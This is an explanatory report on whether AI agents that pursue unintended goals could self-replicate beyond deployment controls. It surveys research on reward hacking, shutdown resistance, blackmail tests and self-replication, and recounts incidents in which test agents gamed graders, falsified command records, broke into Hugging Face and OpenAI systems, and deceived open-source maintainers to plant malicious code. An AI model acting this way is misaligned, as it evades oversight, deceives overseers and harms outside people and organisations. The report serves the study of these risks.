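# AI systems that pursue unintended goals and spread across networks: why deployment controls may not contain them

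## The argument and the terms it uses

Programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next are an old problem in computer security. Since 2023 researchers have asked whether an AI system could spread in the same way, and whether it might do so in pursuit of a goal nobody gave it. The company that runs an AI model can refuse a request, close an account or switch the model off, but only on computers it controls, so a copy on someone else's machine would keep running.

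*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The results suggest that small models may be months away from copying themselves across household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. Such a system might spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling over days, but defenders would struggle to stop it, since closing any one server or account would leave the other copies running.

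The argument that an AI system could escape its developer's control in this way has five premises:

1. A model pursues a goal that nobody intended.
2. It can break into computers that it has no permission to use.
3. It can run on those computers, or set up a working copy of itself there.
4. New copies appear faster than people find and remove the old ones.
5. The controls that a developer ties to its own service therefore no longer reach every copy.

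Each premise can fail while others hold, and the sections below test them in turn. A model with an unintended goal may lack the skill to break into other computers. If it has the skill, it may reach only machines too weak to run it. If its copies do run, administrators may wipe them faster than they multiply. The copies may also depend on the developer's service for their reasoning, in which case the developer can stop them all at once.

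Experiments already show that some of the argument's premises can hold without others. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told AI models to break into a test machine and install a copy of a model there. One small model took full control of the machine in 9 of the 25 runs in which it did not refuse the task, but it never produced a working copy.

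All five premises together are less likely than any one of them. If each were 80% likely and independent of the rest, the chance that all five hold would be about a third. But they are probably not independent. A model that is good at operating unfamiliar computers will tend to be good both at breaking in and at setting up a copy, so multiplying the probabilities underestimates the chance that all five hold.

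### Weights, harnesses and agents

An accounting firm might want a language model to match invoices to payments every night. The model consists of its weights, a file of numbers set by the developer's training process. Running the model on an invoice to produce an answer is called inference. Inference needs enough memory to hold the weights and, for all but small models, fast graphics chips called GPUs.

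The firm can pay for a hosted model, which runs on the developer's or another provider's computers. The firm's software sends each invoice over the internet and gets an answer back, and the weights never leave the provider. The firm can instead download an open-weight model, whose weights are available to anyone, and run it on a server in its own back office. The developer then sees none of the requests and cannot take back the file.

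In both cases the model by itself only produces text. To open a folder or update a ledger, it needs a harness, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes how a simple harness works and calls it "scaffolding". The harness sends the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model writes its next action, sometimes after reasoning about the choice in text. The harness carries out that action on a computer, adds the action and its outcome to the text that the model will read next, and repeats the loop. At the accounting firm, the model might request a list of unpaid invoices, read it, and then request the bank statement for the same week.

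A model that works through steps with tools in this way is an agent. An agent's abilities depend on its harness as well as its weights, which complicates every test of whether a model is dangerous. Kinniment and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, warned that their results put no upper limit on the risk from a model. Someone else could build a better harness around the same weights, or fine-tune the weights, which means training them further on selected material.

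A deployment control is any limit a developer places on how people reach or use a released model, including switching it off. An accounting firm that uses a hosted model is subject to these controls with every request. If the firm instead downloads the weights and runs them on its own computers, its requests never pass through the developer's service.

Suppose the invoice agent starts a second copy of itself on another server without being asked. Safety researchers call a copy or group of agents a rogue deployment when it runs without its developer's authorisation or oversight. This need not involve breaking into a stranger's computer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk of rogue deployments from agents that AI companies use internally, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. A developer still has physical access to a rogue deployment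 on its own machines, but not to a copy on a stranger's machine.

### Conventional worms and worms that reason

A worm is a malicious program that spreads from computer to computer without the attacker having to break into each one separately. Halstead and Righetti (2026) define the related security terms in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. A vulnerability is a flaw that weakens a system's security, an exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is a software update that fixes it. Some worms need a victim to open an email attachment, while others spread without any action by the victim.

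The best-known recent worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, struck in 2017. Both used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked that April. WannaCry encrypted the data on hundreds of thousands of systems within days. Halstead and Righetti put the economic damage at roughly $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya.

A conventional worm of this kind carries a fixed set of exploits and tries them on each machine it reaches. It copies itself to any machine that has one of the flaws they target, but cannot infect a machine whose owner has patched them all. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, note that patching this finite set of flaws has so far been enough to interrupt every such worm. Patching works only if people install the patches, however. A patch for the flaw behind WannaCry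 and NotPetya had been available for months before either struck.

Guan and colleagues, a team based mainly at the University of Toronto, built an experimental worm and ran it on an isolated network. A language model inside the worm examines each target, works out a way in, and revises the plan when an attempt fails. The team calls this "generated logic", in contrast to the "encoded logic" of older worms. A conventional worm built around one flaw in file-sharing software could not infect the accounting firm's server if the firm had patched that flaw. A worm that reasons about its target might still find that the server shares a password with the office camera. Reused passwords, which software patches cannot fix, were among the weaknesses the Toronto worm exploited, according to the team's blog, cleverhans.

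A worm that reasons could tailor its attacks to each target at low cost. Until now, as Guan and colleagues describe it, an attacker could either have skilled people tailor a break-in to one target at high cost, or release a worm that spread cheaply but worked only against the flaws its author had foreseen.

Unlike older worms, an AI worm also needs a model to do its reasoning. It can carry the weights with it, download them again from a public site, or send queries to a copy on a more powerful machine. Security experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* considered this a serious handicap for large models, because moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably produce a lot of suspicious traffic. This objection is weaker for the small models that Zhou and Freeman studied.

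### Autonomous replication and adaptation

Much of the research on AI systems that spread goes back to a definition in the 2023 paper by Kinniment and colleagues. They called a system capable of autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA, to the extent that it can do all of the following without help:

- earn an income, perhaps from freelance jobs or from cybercrime;
- turn that income, or anything else it holds, into more computing power;
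- install its own weights and scaffolding on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

A system could meet the ARA standard by breaking into computers, or by earning money honestly and renting servers with it. A worm that steals all its computing power might never earn anything, so it would fall short of ARA but still be very hard to remove.

The definition also doesn't require a system to be able to steal its own weights from its developer or otherwise escape the developer's control, though many people would expect it to. Kinniment and colleagues wanted a threshold that would still be useful after the weights had been leaked or stolen. At that point the system no longer needs to escape, and criminals may have trained it further.

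Later work defines autonomous replication differently. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who built the RepliBench tests for the UK government's AI Security Institute, include getting model weights out as one of its four parts, along with obtaining resources, replicating onto new computers, and persisting there for long periods. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, record a variant from Anthropic that places more emphasis on exploiting software flaws and deceiving people.

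Self-replication is narrower than any of these. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it as an agent setting up, without human supervision, a complete working replica of itself on other machines, including the weights, the application code and the software environment they run in. An agent can do that on a server someone gave it, without earning money or breaking into anything. A report that a model "can self-replicate" may therefore establish only one premise of the larger argument, that the model can copy itself.

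The agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested in 2023 were far from capable of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). The researchers worried about how little anyone could say about the limits of a system that was capable of it. A developer can estimate what a model might do in one supervised session, but it is much harder to estimate what thousands or millions of copies might do over years of running time. The copies could spend money to increase their numbers and speed, fine-tune themselves, and perhaps train more capable successors. They might improve at a specific catastrophic task, such as designing biological weapons. Even crude activities such as ransomware, blackmail or paying people to commit crimes could do serious harm at that scale.

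*The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, notes that some AI systems capable of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) might spread widely yet be far from able to cause large-scale damage. But if a catastrophically dangerous system had the same abilities, shutting it down "could prove extraordinarily difficult".

### Who starts the spread, and whether a model would try

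A person could launch a self-replicating AI system on purpose, as criminals and governments have launched worms before, or an AI agent could begin to spread on its own initiative. If a thief uses an AI worm to attack an accounting firm, the worm is pursuing a goal the thief intended. But if the firm's own invoice agent starts breaking into neighbouring machines, something has gone wrong in how the agent acquired its goals, which researchers call misalignment.

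A worm that someone launches faces fewer obstacles than an agent acting alone, because its author supplies the goal, picks an open-weight model and builds the harness. Air and colleagues explain that an agent running on a hosted model must get its weights out of the developer's computers or recreate them elsewhere, and that the most capable models may need specialised hardware wherever they run. They do not regard these barriers as permanent, because small models are improving quickly and an agent might install a different, smaller model in place of itself. The experts who spoke to Live Science considered attackers who use AI the more immediate worry.

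Most published estimates of the danger in one case cannot be applied to the other. For instance, Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage if AI helped people write worms like WannaCry. They concentrate on worms that cannot rewrite their own code after release, so their figures do not measure the risk from an agent that spreads by itself, or even from a worm that people launch and that can reason.

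The remaining distinction is between capability, whether a system can do something, and propensity, whether it tends to try. Most experiments on replication measure capability. When the models in the 2023 study refused a step, the human overseers replaced the refusal with a sentence of agreement and let the run continue, because the aim was to test capability. Air and colleagues likewise told their agents to replicate. Success in either study is evidence of what a model could do when instructed, but doesn't show whether it would do so unasked.

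An AI system's ability to replicate itself can change independently of its tendency to try. Air and colleagues cite evaluations by the AI Security Institute in which a measure of self-replication capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in those evaluations.

Low propensity is the main safeguard against a capable agent spreading on its own initiative. It offers little protection against a person with an open-weight model, who can tell the model to spread and, if it refuses, fine-tune the refusals away.

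## How AI agents come to pursue goals nobody intended

An AI agent spreads on its own initiative only if spreading would serve some goal it has. Such a goal can arise without anyone writing a malicious one. Training may reward something slightly different from what the developer wanted. A stranger's password, or a second copy of the agent, may be useful for completing an ordinary assignment. Instructions may contradict each other, or emphasize success so strongly that breaking a rule seems to be part of the job. The accounting firm's invoice agent could go wrong in any of these ways.

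### Training that rewards the measured result

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automated process called a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. A grader can score only what it can measure. Suppose the developer wants the invoice model to find the payment that belongs to each invoice, but the grader counts how many invoices the model leaves open. The model can get full marks by finding every payment, or by moving the invoices that are hard to match into an account called "miscellaneous" and closing them. If it happens on the second method first, training will reinforce that method, and the firm will end up with an agent that hides discrepancies.

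Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well by a route its designers did not intend. Programming tasks are prone to it because the grader is often just a set of tests that the finished code must pass. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested leading coding models on new problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model searched for the answers anyway, for instance by looking through the project's history for the official fix, and they did so mostly on the hardest problems. Gui attributes this to the models' training in environments that did leak answers, where searching for them was rewarded.

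Models can carry such shortcuts from one kind of task to another. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained three small models in an environment where they could cheat, and tested them on a separate, standard set of programming problems. One model's rate of reward hacking on those problems rose from 3% before training to 38% after.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for similar behaviour in its cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to break into a simulated system within set rules. AISI counts any forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut as cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it checked tried to cheat in some runs. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones, so the institute thinks the details of training matter a lot. When asked afterwards, the models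 described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

A model that cheats on tests may have learned only a few tricks, or it may have a more general tendency to seek reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this general tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Ordinary testing can easily miss this, because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

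The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the models believed. They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, then fine-tuned two copies of each snapshot on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%.

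So the model's behaviour depended more on its beliefs about the grader as training went on. The late snapshot already broke most such promises before it had learned from any of the documents, at a rate close to the 87%. These figures don't measure the o3 that OpenAI released, which did have safety training. But the result does connect reward hacking to a broader tendency to act on beliefs about what the grader wants. In a similar comparison by the same team, an open-weight model deliberately trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preferences by 86 percentage points on average, against 33 for the unmodified model.

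Højmark and colleagues worry most about how a reward-seeking model behaves where no grader is present, because nothing there ties its behaviour to the developer's wishes. A copy of an agent on a stranger's computer would be in that position. They also note that a model might seek approval for its own sake, or use it to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification.

### Assignments that make access and survival useful

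An instrumental goal is a goal that a system pursues because it helps with another goal. Suppose the accounting firm tells its agent to match every invoice by morning. Some of the bank statements are in a folder that the agent has no permission to open, and the firm's technician plans to switch the server off at midnight. Nobody told the agent to get passwords or stay switched on, but an employee's password would let it open the folder, and delaying the shutdown would give it time to finish. A copy of the agent on another server could also continue the work if the original stopped.

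Omohundro gave an early general statement of this argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008). Omohundro argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still be harmful, because intelligent systems, unless carefully designed, will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, both of which help with almost any goal. A later version on the website Self-Aware Systems (2013) uses the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot needs computing power to choose its moves and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so it will form subgoals of getting them. Omohundro also expected such systems to copy themselves and place the copies far apart, so that losing any one would matter less.

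The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this argument leaves out a step between the claim that survival would help an agent achieve a goal and the claim that the agent is likely to pursue survival. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) points out that an agent may have many goals, and some may count against survival. If the invoice agent gave more weight to the technician's wishes than to the invoices, it would let the server go down. Whether it resists depends on its goals and how it balances them, and the argument alone establishes neither.

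Experiments can measure how often agents use forbidden means when those means would help. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office-style tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that was usually against the rules. In one task, the agent had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. It could reduce the service's use of resources and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Each model attempted eight versions of every task three times. The models took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs, or 5.1%.

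How useful the shortcut was affected how often agents took it far more than pressure to succeed did. In the basic version, agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, leaving the shortcut as the only way to complete the task, agents took it in 37 of 210. Telling agents that success was critical made no difference. When the rules permitted the shortcut, agents used it less often if it didn't help with the task. Most agents that took a shortcut had tried the official procedure first.

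Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. When the official route was blocked in the budget task, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and noted that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues conclude that instrumental incentives probably explain part of the behaviour, but they found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

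Copying itself is another means an agent might use. Tests in 2024 showed that leading models could try to copy their own weights, though Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues class those tests as strongly nudged. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, wanted to see what agents would do without an explicit instruction to replicate. They told each agent that it was a service running on a cluster, which is a group of computers that share work, and gave it one of two jobs:

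- In the first, requests were piling up and the agent had to bring its load back to a healthy level. Adding copies of the service was the normal remedy, and three were enough.
- In the second, an automated process kept removing copies to save resources, and the agent had to keep its service continuously available. The researchers counted the task as complete only if the agent set up a separate group of copies outside the one that was shrinking.

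Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models, counting a few twice because they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each had ten attempts at each job. They report that over half showed a "pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication". Of the 21, 14 overused copies at least once in the first job and 11 did so in the second.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds because both jobs called for more copies. The agents that the researchers flagged made too many, rather than deciding to replicate against anyone's wishes. For hosted models such as Claude, a "copy" contained only the agent's software and settings, while the model stayed on the provider's computers. An agent that starts eight copies when three would be enough has not escaped, though it is wasteful and could disrupt a business.

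The experiment does show that an agent's behaviour can change greatly with its circumstances. Claude Sonnet 4 never overused copies in the first job but did so in nine of ten attempts at the second. Qwen-2.5-72b did so in every attempt at the first job and never in the second. Zhang and colleagues also tested the first job with a ban on using the cluster's resources, and then with both the ban and a threat to shut the agent down and replace it if it failed. OpenAI's o4-mini made copies in nine of ten attempts at the original job, two of ten under the ban, and three of ten under the ban with the threat. The researchers interpret the increase from two to three as a sign of self-preservation, but the difference is only one attempt.

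### Instructions that conflict or leave too much open

Suppose one partner at the accounting firm sets up an agent to pay suppliers as soon as invoices arrive, so that the firm earns early-payment discounts. Another partner sets up an agent to keep as much cash as possible in the bank until the end of the month. Neither partner tells the other. Every morning, each agent finds that something has undone its work, and each has the access to lock the other out. Both agents are doing what a partner asked, but neither partner intended them to compete for control of the firm's bank account.

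In August 2026, Anthropic staged a conflict of this kind, which its paper *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes. Researchers started three copies of the same model and asked each to rewrite a program on a shared machine in a different programming language. At first, the copies had no information about one another. The researchers watched them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each of several Claude models.

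All the models soon treated the other agents' changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage those agents, though no one had asked them to. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and planted malicious code that appeared to belong to another agent. Some of the malware copied itself, though Anthropic does not say in how many runs this happened. The agents already had extensive control over the shared machine, so the experiment is better evidence of their readiness to sabotage one another than of their ability to break into new computers.

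The models differed mainly in how the conflicts ended. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent forcing the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of them one agent locked the others out and later reversed the lockout. After a truce, agents often removed their malicious code, left written apologies and asked for a human to step in. In several runs the Mythos 5 agents instead held a performance contest between the programming languages. This ended the sabotage, but the losing agents gave up the task their user had set, so the user got a different language from the one requested.

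An agent can also pursue an unintended goal by taking an instruction too literally. Anthropic gives the example of "buy me new shoes", which a sensible assistant would take to include a size and a budget. Prompts that tell an agent to succeed by any means make the problem worse. The security company Irregular tested agents with such prompts in a simulated corporate network and described the results in *Emergent Cyber Behavior* (March 2026). In one scenario, a user asked for a fact that appeared only in a restricted company report. The research agent could not open the report and said so. The agent relaying its instructions, which had been prompted not to take no for an answer, pushed it to exploit weaknesses in the document system. The research agent then found a flaw, gave itself administrator access and retrieved the report.

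The user's request was ordinary in that scenario, but in Irregular's other two it was malicious. An intruder asked a backup agent to download malware, and a user demanded that a pair of writing agents publish a password. The agents mostly refused, but in some runs they worked around security software that blocked them, although nobody had told them to. Irregular thinks the contributing factors included freedom to run any command, urgent wording in the prompts, error messages that encouraged workarounds, and agents urging each other on. The company doesn't name the models or report rates, so its experiments show that this can happen with common kinds of prompts, but not how often.

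This also happens outside simulations. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

### Finishing the task or wanting to survive

Nearly all the agents in these experiments misbehaved while doing an assigned task. An agent that uses someone else's password to finish processing invoices may have no use for it afterwards. A lasting drive to survive or gain power would be more worrying, because it would persist from one task to the next and might outweigh an instruction to stop.

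In staged tests, models have behaved in ways that look like a drive to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments from 2025 in which models blackmailed a user to prevent a shutdown. In the best-known case, Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the system down that afternoon. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

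In a larger set of experiments, some models resisted shutdown even though they had no one to blackmail. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Each model was asked to solve a list of maths problems and warned partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger its own shutdown. o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided shutdown and kept answering questions in 88% to 95% of trials. When they were also told to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown should take priority over everything else.

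Thorstad does not find the original result surprising, because the researchers had told the models to complete a task and gave them no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning in the same set-up and traces the resistance to a misguided attempt to finish what the model took to be its main job. When the Google DeepMind team made clear that complying with shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared. According to Thorstad, it also disappeared when the team told models that they were about to be wiped and replaced by a better system. If the models had been trying to survive, that news should have made them resist more.

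Thorstad accepts that some future systems will resist shutdown in some situations, but disputes that they would do so when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe. Schlatter's team studied one harmless task, and most of the persistent resistance came from one of thirteen models. A catastrophe would also set back many of the goals an agent might have, which gives the agent a reason to accept being switched off.

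Other tests support the sceptics. Hopman, Elstner and colleagues (2026) gave agents realistic opportunities to scheme in order to preserve themselves or gain resources. Scheming rates were near zero, with a maximum of 3% for one model in one setting. Prompts designed to encourage scheming could raise the rate sharply, but wording taken from the prompts of real commercial agents rarely did. The AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations when it assessed agents inside AI companies. Its *Progress Report* (2026) records that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

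Task completion does not explain all self-preservation, however. In *SurvAIval* (2026), agents that tried to preserve themselves mentioned what would happen to them 37% of the time, the task 30% of the time, and other people 19% of the time. These stated reasons may not be the real cause, so the researchers also changed the situations. A coding agent told to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of some notes. In another scenario, agents resisted a cost cut at least as often when it threatened an ordinary tool as when it threatened the agent. Much of what looks like self-preservation may therefore be an attempt to protect something else, but that does not explain why the coding agent sometimes resisted when no clinic notes were at stake.

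Tests may also miss the tendencies they are meant to detect. In 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs that a model suspected it was being tested, but they could not count suspicions that the models did not write down. Højmark and colleagues describe reward-seeking models and expect reward-seeking to increase as companies do more reinforcement learning. Such a model could score well on safety tests because it had learned what graders reward.

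However, an agent can spread without a lasting drive to survive. If it resists shutdown only to finish its work, a clear instruction or the end of the task may stop it. But someone has to foresee the conflict to write that instruction, and some tasks have no end. The agents in Zhang's second job had to keep a service available indefinitely, and copies of an agent with a task like that could keep treating their own removal as a problem to solve.

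## Break-ins by AI agents during assigned tasks

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not told them to access it. In August, AISI reported that agents in one of its own tests had tried to deceive strangers online. The agents in both cases were working on assigned tasks. These incidents bear mostly on the first two premises of the argument, an unintended goal and the ability to break in, because none of the agents is known to have set up a copy of its model elsewhere.

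### The test and the message board

OpenAI was running a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent software with a known vulnerability, which the agent has to use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Under the instructions, an agent that used any other route would fail. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another. To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products.

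Many of the tasks had no solution. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended vulnerability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

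According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began during training two months earlier. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that required files from the internet, which it could not reach. It tried to get online by compromising Artifactory, an internal store of software packages and one of the few services it could access, but failed. Four days later, an agent missing a different file left a note in the store asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, using the store as a message board. By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through the store, and a month later some had gained administrator control of it.

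OpenAI staff saw parts of this as it happened. One team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board, and they decided the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the store offline. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages. The company then believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

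### The attack on Hugging Face

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs the events from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, each of which records one agent's actions and written reasoning.

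On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in the rebuilt store. Over 50 agents were posting there within a few hours, and about 1,200 of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched eventually did. They soon found a way to work out the flag for any task without breaking into the target, and submitting that flag would have earned full marks. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag, although OpenAI's version did not.

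Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist. They tried to replace their targets with easier ones, find out how the grader worked, and alter the records of their own actions. A few agents coordinated the work and assigned tasks. Some agents that had nearly used up their budgets ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Wijk and colleagues found 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had falsified the recorded result of a command, in every case as a small trial of the method.

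Agents also began looking for clues outside OpenAI. On 9 July they took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was using to run similar hacking tasks. This access gave them an easier route to the internet. The next day an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online and shared them on the message board. By the morning of 11 July agents could read private files on Hugging Face's servers, and by that afternoon they were running their own code there.

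When the attack began, 533 agents were already established on the message board, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. About 700 agents took part in total. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI did not stop the attack, because it did not know about it. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents shut down at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators had identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, but do not know which one. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data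 had been affected. OpenAI discovered three days later that the intruders were probably its own agents.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

Wijk and colleagues infer that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so that they could trick it. Stealing answers seems to have mattered less, since many agents were already confident that their task had no answer. OpenAI gives more weight to ordinary cheating and calls the search for solutions online a primary driver. It also says that worries about the grader kept many agents going for days after they had obtained the correct flag. Both accounts describe reward hacking, but on a much larger scale than when a coding model looks up the official fix.

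Some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that they were going too far. One wrote that using a leaked credential to attack an outside company was "arguably unauthorized", but cited the goal of finding a solution as a reason to continue. Another paused because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face. A different agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the agent that had paused took this as authorisation. Others refused to take part, including one that called the intrusion "clearly unethical".

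Most attempts to falsify records targeted the automated grader. Greenblatt (2026) notes in a summary of the investigation that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In one of the worst examples, an agent attached a misleading description to a malicious code change.

These conclusions about motive depend on what the agents wrote, which may not be what caused their behaviour. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reading about. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI did not include how the behaviour arose in training.

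The agents moved code, credentials and messages onto other companies' computers, but the models kept running at OpenAI, so the attack lost its coordinators when their runs ended. The information that agents had gathered outlasted them. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the first message board existed, and once testing resumed, that model's agents rebuilt the board by a different method in about a day. After 13 July, a new wave of agents found the rebuilt board and adopted conventions that earlier agents had developed.

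### Agents on OpenAI's own research computers

Between 13 and 19 July, agents went further into OpenAI's own network. On 19 July, agents in one test run took full control of the machine running their sandbox and moved to other connected machines. In a separate run that day, agents based on a different internal model found a key and some code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. By the end of the day, agents had administrator control over a cluster of research computers. Axios reports that they had also been able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

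OpenAI has attributed some of that day's activity to five agents, in a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026). The five built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. The task that led to the alert on 19 July was still ExploitGym, so these agents had reached the system that was testing them.

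That alert, about unusual account activity, finally led OpenAI to act. In the first hours of 20 July its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, and shut down 311 sections of the package store that agents had used for messages. They also blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down everything that used the research model and closely related models, and had locked away their weights. But on 29 July it found one more version still in use. Finding every version took ten days, even though they ran on systems that OpenAI controlled.

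Outside critics have focused on how long the activity went unnoticed. Leech and Fraser (2026), in *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack*, point out that OpenAI repeatedly failed to detect and respond to it over two months, although it took place on the company's own infrastructure and in something close to English. OpenAI accepts much of this. It already had automated monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these tests. When it later ran its current monitors on the records, it found that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. California later sued the company over the attack.

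### The AI Security Institute's test

AISI's case began on 25 July, five days after OpenAI started shutting its agents down. The agents' task was to solve a cyber range, a simulated network built to resemble a real one. Solving a range can mean, for example, finding a protected piece of data inside it. AISI gave the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

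AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 runs with seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind.

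In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the people who maintained the project, invented several identities, and used those identities to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the change. The agent also sent files and messages to real people, hoping that they or their AI coding tools would run its code. One person who suspected a file was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment.

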